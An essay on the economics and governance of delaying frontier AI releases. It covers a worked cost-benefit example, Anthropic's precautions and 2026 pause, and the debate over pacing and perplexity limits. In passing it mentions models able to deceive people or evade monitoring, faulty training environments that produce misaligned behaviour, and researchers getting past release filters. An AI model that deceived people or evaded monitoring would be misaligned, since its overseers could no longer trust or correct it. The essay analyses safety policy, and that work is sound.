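All the figures in this example are invented. A developer has a model ready for release. The chance that the model causes a disaster is *p* = 1%, and the disaster would do *L* = $100 billion of damage. If the developer waits, it can add a safeguard that removes a share *r* of the risk. The safeguard may turn out to be useless (*r* = 0) or may remove 60% of the risk, and the two are equally likely, so on average it removes 30%. The expected gain from waiting is

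*p* × *r* × *L* = 0.01 × 0.3 × $100 billion = $300 million

Waiting costs the developer $400 million, mostly because customers go to its rivals. The rivals gain $350 million from this, so that amount is not a loss to society. Customers who put up with a worse product lose $50 million. The cost to society is therefore 400 − 350 + 50, or $100 million. On average, society is $200 million better off if the developer waits, even though the safeguard does nothing half the time.

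The developer, however, would bear only 5% of the damage from a disaster, so the safeguard is worth $15 million to it. It would lose $385 million on average by waiting, so it releases the model.

Making the developer pay for all the damage would not change this decision. The safeguard would then be worth $300 million to the developer, which is still less than the $400 million it would lose to rivals. Mowshowitz and Amodei both want to keep developers liable for the harm they cause, but think liability is not enough by itself. In this example, the developer also needs some assurance that its rivals will wait.

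Suppose a rule makes every developer with a similar model wait the same length of time. Customers then can't switch to another company's new model, so each developer only postpones its sales and loses $100 million instead of $400 million. But users lose more for the same reason. If they lose $100 million per model, the cost to society rises to $200 million. The table shows the results in millions of dollars per model.

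| Chance of disaster | Who waits | Expected gain | Cost to society | Net result for society | Net result for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | One developer | 300 | 100 | +200 | −385 |
| 0.1% | One developer | 30 | 100 | −70 | −398.5 |
| 1% | All of them | 300 | 200 | +100 | −85 |
| 0.1% | All of them | 30 | 200 | −170 | −98.5 |

Society should delay the release if the chance of disaster is 1%, but not if it is 0.1%. Waiting becomes worthwhile above about 0.33% if one developer waits and 0.67% if they all do. No test can reliably distinguish 0.1% from 1%, so two careful people could look at the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

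The example overstates how much one developer reduces the risk by waiting alone. If its rivals' models are just as dangerous, a criminal can use one of those instead, so the delay removes much less than 30% of the risk. A rule that covers every developer therefore has a greater downside for society but is also more likely to reduce the danger.

Calculations like this are also easy to abuse. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1% should use the average, 0.55%, which comes mostly from the higher estimate and favours waiting in the case where one developer waits. If the disaster would do $100 trillion of damage, a chance of one in 100,000 produces the same expected gain of $300 million. Nobody can rule out a chance that small, so anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster could justify delaying almost any release.

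### Learning during the wait

The developer can also run a short trial before deciding whether to wait the full period. Suppose the trial costs society $20 million of the $100 million and shows whether the safeguard works. The developer then releases the model at once if the safeguard is useless, or finishes the safeguard at a further cost of $80 million if it works. With a 1% chance of disaster, the trial raises society's average gain from $200 million to $240 million.

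The trial matters more when the decision is close. At a 0.3% chance of disaster, committing to the full wait loses society $10 million on average, but starting with the trial gains it $30 million. A short delay can therefore be worthwhile when a long one is not, provided that someone checks the result and ends the delay if the safeguard has failed. At 0.1%, even the trial is a waste, because the full wait would not be worthwhile even if the safeguard worked.

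People also learn by releasing models. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse, and released larger versions in stages over the year. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) later called this fear "a misplaced worry", but said it helped lead OpenAI to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing models in steps and learning from how people use them.

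Caution over GPT-2 may have been right even though the model proved harmless. If developers took precautions against a hundred separate 1% risks, about 99 of the precautions would look needless afterwards. Learning from releases works well when early mistakes are small and the developer can correct them, as with GPT-2, but poorly if the first serious mistake could be a catastrophe. Altman allows for this in his principles by promising caution under uncertainty and "relaxing constraints with more evidence".

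### Precautions that Anthropic has taken

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with protections it called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Its policy required these for a model that could substantially help someone with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but its testing could no longer rule it out, as it had for earlier models. The company added filters against requests for help with such weapons. It also added more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the computers holding the model's weights.

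The company had some evidence that the filters worked. Earlier that year, its researchers had reported that a filter of this type cut the success rate of a large set of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It also refused slightly more harmless requests and used about 24% more computing power. Nobody could say how many, if any, of the attacks it stopped would have led to a weapon. The protections were in place at launch, so the case involved unproven safeguards but no long delay. It shows that a developer can reverse the usual burden of proof by adding safeguards unless it can show that a model is safe enough without them.

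In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that maintain important software, which delayed access for everyone else. Anthropic knew the model could find serious flaws, including some that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, as Axios reported. The company did not know how many criminals would use such an ability or how much a head start would help the maintainers.

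Nine weeks later Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, and Amazon's researchers soon got past some of its filters. The delay would have partly failed if its purpose had been to perfect the filters. But any flaw that a software maintainer repaired in those nine weeks stays repaired whether or not the filters work. A delay is more likely to be worthwhile if it gives other people time to strengthen their defences than if its benefit depends on a single safeguard.

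In November 2026 Anthropic announced three measures at once.

| Measure | When the wait ends | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Delay training the next model | After at least six weeks, in January | Better security for the weights and better alignment |
| Pause general release of new frontier models | When filters against misuse have improved | Less risk from criminals and other hostile users |
| Keep each new frontier model out of research on making later models more capable | After 14 days | A first experiment with a limit on how fast AI can improve AI |

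Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay in training. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic had already reassigned dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

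Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. If investors had expected the delay to lose the company much business, the price should have fallen. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had spread over the weekend. Still, the rise suggests that waiting may sometimes cost a developer much less than the $400 million in the example, perhaps because customers and investors value a reputation for care.

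Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a round of training and would have used its computers for something else in those weeks anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. The transfer of staff, which is expensive and hard to fake, makes a sham less likely. But Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether its security and alignment have improved enough, and Nolan reports that it may extend the delay if they haven't.

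### The argument over pace

Waiting before one release gives a developer time to protect one model. Pacing is more ambitious, because it slows the whole field.

The employees' petition of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked for help developing the "technical and governance tools" for a slowdown, as quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It did not ask anyone to slow down that month, which made it easier for people who disagreed about timing to sign. OpenAI helped with the wording, according to Axios. Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause.

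Amodei went further in September, arguing that developers had to start slowing down. He thought that earlier calls for a pause, such as those in 2023, had made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks coherently, so studying these dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, which gives researchers something to study. His reasons for urgency were the break-in at Hugging Face and recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which he thought had been greatly speeding up progress since about the summer.

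In his November essay, he turned this into proposals for a law. A developer would have to assess the risks whenever it started to train a new frontier model or use it internally. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that officials would be able to stop the training or use of a model that had passed certain levels of ability if its safety and security had not improved to match. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future ones, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small trial of this idea.

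On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman present human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. They say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't.

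### Measuring how capable a model is

A limit needs a measure. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed the week before. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a vast amount of writing and code. For a text of *N* tokens (words or parts of words),

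log perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of log *P*(each token, given those before it)

If a model always gave the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. A better model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower. Researchers call the logarithm of perplexity the pretraining loss.

The measure is useful because a developer can calculate it before turning a model into a product, and because it reflects improvements in method that a limit on computing power would miss. It can also show a change in the pace of progress. OpenAI published figures for 13 models, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

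Jared Kaplan of Anthropic welcomed the data and published his company's own figures, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure is a poor basis for a limit unless other measures accompany it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), sets out his three objections.

Perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for solving problems or completing tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same perplexity, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had lower perplexity than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.

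A developer could also make its loss look worse without weakening its model, for instance by changing how it trains, and so stay under the limit while giving up almost nothing. A limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

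Other evidence supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar perplexity scores, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training. He adds that differences in data and in how models divide up text make scores hard to compare between companies. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best ones. He doubts he can assume the leading companies' models behave similarly, but if they do, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

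Halving the speed would still be a large effect, and Mowshowitz thinks the measure is highly useful despite its faults. Kaplan wants to track it alongside the abilities of fully trained models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Four measures would be harder to cheat than one, but they would require more judgement, since somebody would have to decide what to do when they conflicted.

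### How much time a delay gains

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, thinks the companies' plans are far too weak. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's estimates of how much later dangerous or transformative abilities would arrive.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay in training | 2 to 3 days for dangerous abilities |
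| A 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; 4 weeks for automation of nearly all office work |
| The same wait, but lasting 60 to 90 days | About 2 months; about 3.5 to 5 months |

The first estimate is so small because Anthropic's other research continues. While one large training run is delayed, staff can still improve the methods they will use in it, which makes up much of the lost time. A waiting period before using each new model recurs with every generation and slows the process by which AI improves AI. The estimates come from the group's own model of AI progress and are very uncertain. Those for the waiting periods also assume the rule applies to every small improvement in a model, and the group thinks its figure for the six-week delay is slightly too low.

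The figure of two to three days is a fair answer to anyone who hoped that Anthropic's delay would give society more time to prepare. It has little bearing on whether six weeks of security work was worthwhile. If the work prevents a theft that would otherwise happen in February, the delay will have been useful even if the next model arrives almost on schedule.

The forecasters disagree with Amodei mainly about how long the slowdown must last. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The forecasters think making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries will have to slow down together. They want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China refused, American developers would resume, but as slowly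 as they could without falling behind.

Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks developers can make AI safe if they are careful. The forecasters' plan would let American companies restart if talks with China failed. This reduces the danger of losing to China, but only if officials notice the failure in time. The plan also assumes that a pause would make Chinese leaders more willing to negotiate, when they might use the time to catch up instead. The case for a pause would be stronger if alignment research kept producing unwelcome surprises, and weaker if researchers could verify a model's goals.

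### What an overseer can add

An overseer can make rival developers delay their releases together, which no developer can arrange alone. In the worked example, delaying together reduces a developer's cost by three-quarters. Each developer would still lose $85 million on average, so a voluntary agreement might not last long without someone to enforce it.

Somebody also has to check that developers use the delay for its stated purpose. A company could spend six weeks improving its security, or preparing a larger training run to make up for lost time. Embedded evaluators could find out which, and compare how long skilled attackers took to get past the safeguards before and after the wait.

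An overseer can also consider effects on people outside the company. The developer in the example ignores $285 million of expected benefit from the safeguard because it would go to others. It may also ignore what users lose when a whole industry delays its releases. An overseer should consider both, though fear of blame may make it too cautious.

The difficulty is that an overseer can't require a precaution if its rules let it act only on known dangers. Neither Anthropic's June framework nor its leaked bill would clearly have allowed an agency to require the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, because the company's tests had not shown that the model was dangerous.

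An overseer that needs no proof at all could delay any model by pointing to a remote enough catastrophe, and nobody could show that it was wrong. The Commerce Department's unexplained letter in June gives developers a reason to worry about this.

The AI Futures Project accepts that officials would have to make disputed judgements. Lifland writes that the power to block models has "many huge problems" but is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. An earlier proposal from the group would avoid some of these judgements. Each frontier company would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Officials would not have to decide whether a particular model was dangerous, and they could not easily use the rule to punish one company. But the same restriction would apply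 in safe periods and dangerous ones. The group warns that most of the time gained would come early on, when models are weaker and extra time is less valuable.

### Short delays that expire

A compromise would let an agency order a short delay on weaker evidence than it would need to block a model. The agency might have to name the safeguard, explain in writing why the danger is plausible and the safeguard might help, and say what result would end the delay early. The delay would lapse after 30 days, but the agency could renew it once, for another 30, if work during the first 30 days had produced evidence that the safeguard was useful.

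This copies the trial in the worked example, in which society accepts a small loss to learn whether a longer wait is worthwhile. It would also fit most of what Anthropic has done voluntarily. Two 30-day periods would have covered all but three days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, and would cover the six-week delay in training. They would not be enough for new alignment methods that take a year to develop. Those require an agreement on pacing, which a legislature should approve because it would affect the whole industry.

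Expiry dates limit abuse but don't prevent it. Losing the first 60 days of sales could seriously hurt a company that officials disliked. An equal-treatment rule would help, and would also stop customers from leaving one developer for another. Someone other than the agency, such as a court or an independent panel, should decide whether to renew a delay, because the officials who ordered it will not want to admit that it achieved nothing.

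A fixed wait for every new frontier model would leave officials less room for favouritism, but it could be wasteful. Suppose one model in ten has a 1% chance of causing the $100 billion disaster and the other nine have a 0.01% chance. Making all ten wait would bring an average benefit of about $33 million per model, at a cost of $200 million each. If the agency can pick out the dangerous model and delay only that one and its close equivalents, each delay brings an average gain of $100 million after subtracting its cost. Evaluators who can rank models by risk are therefore valuable even if they cannot measure the risks exactly.

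Early access for users such as hospitals, researchers and software maintainers would make waiting cheaper. If it preserved half the benefits of release, the cost to society in the example would fall from $200 million to $100 million per model, and waiting would be worthwhile at a 0.33% chance of disaster instead of 0.67%. To limit lobbying for early access, the agency would need to publish its criteria before the first delay.
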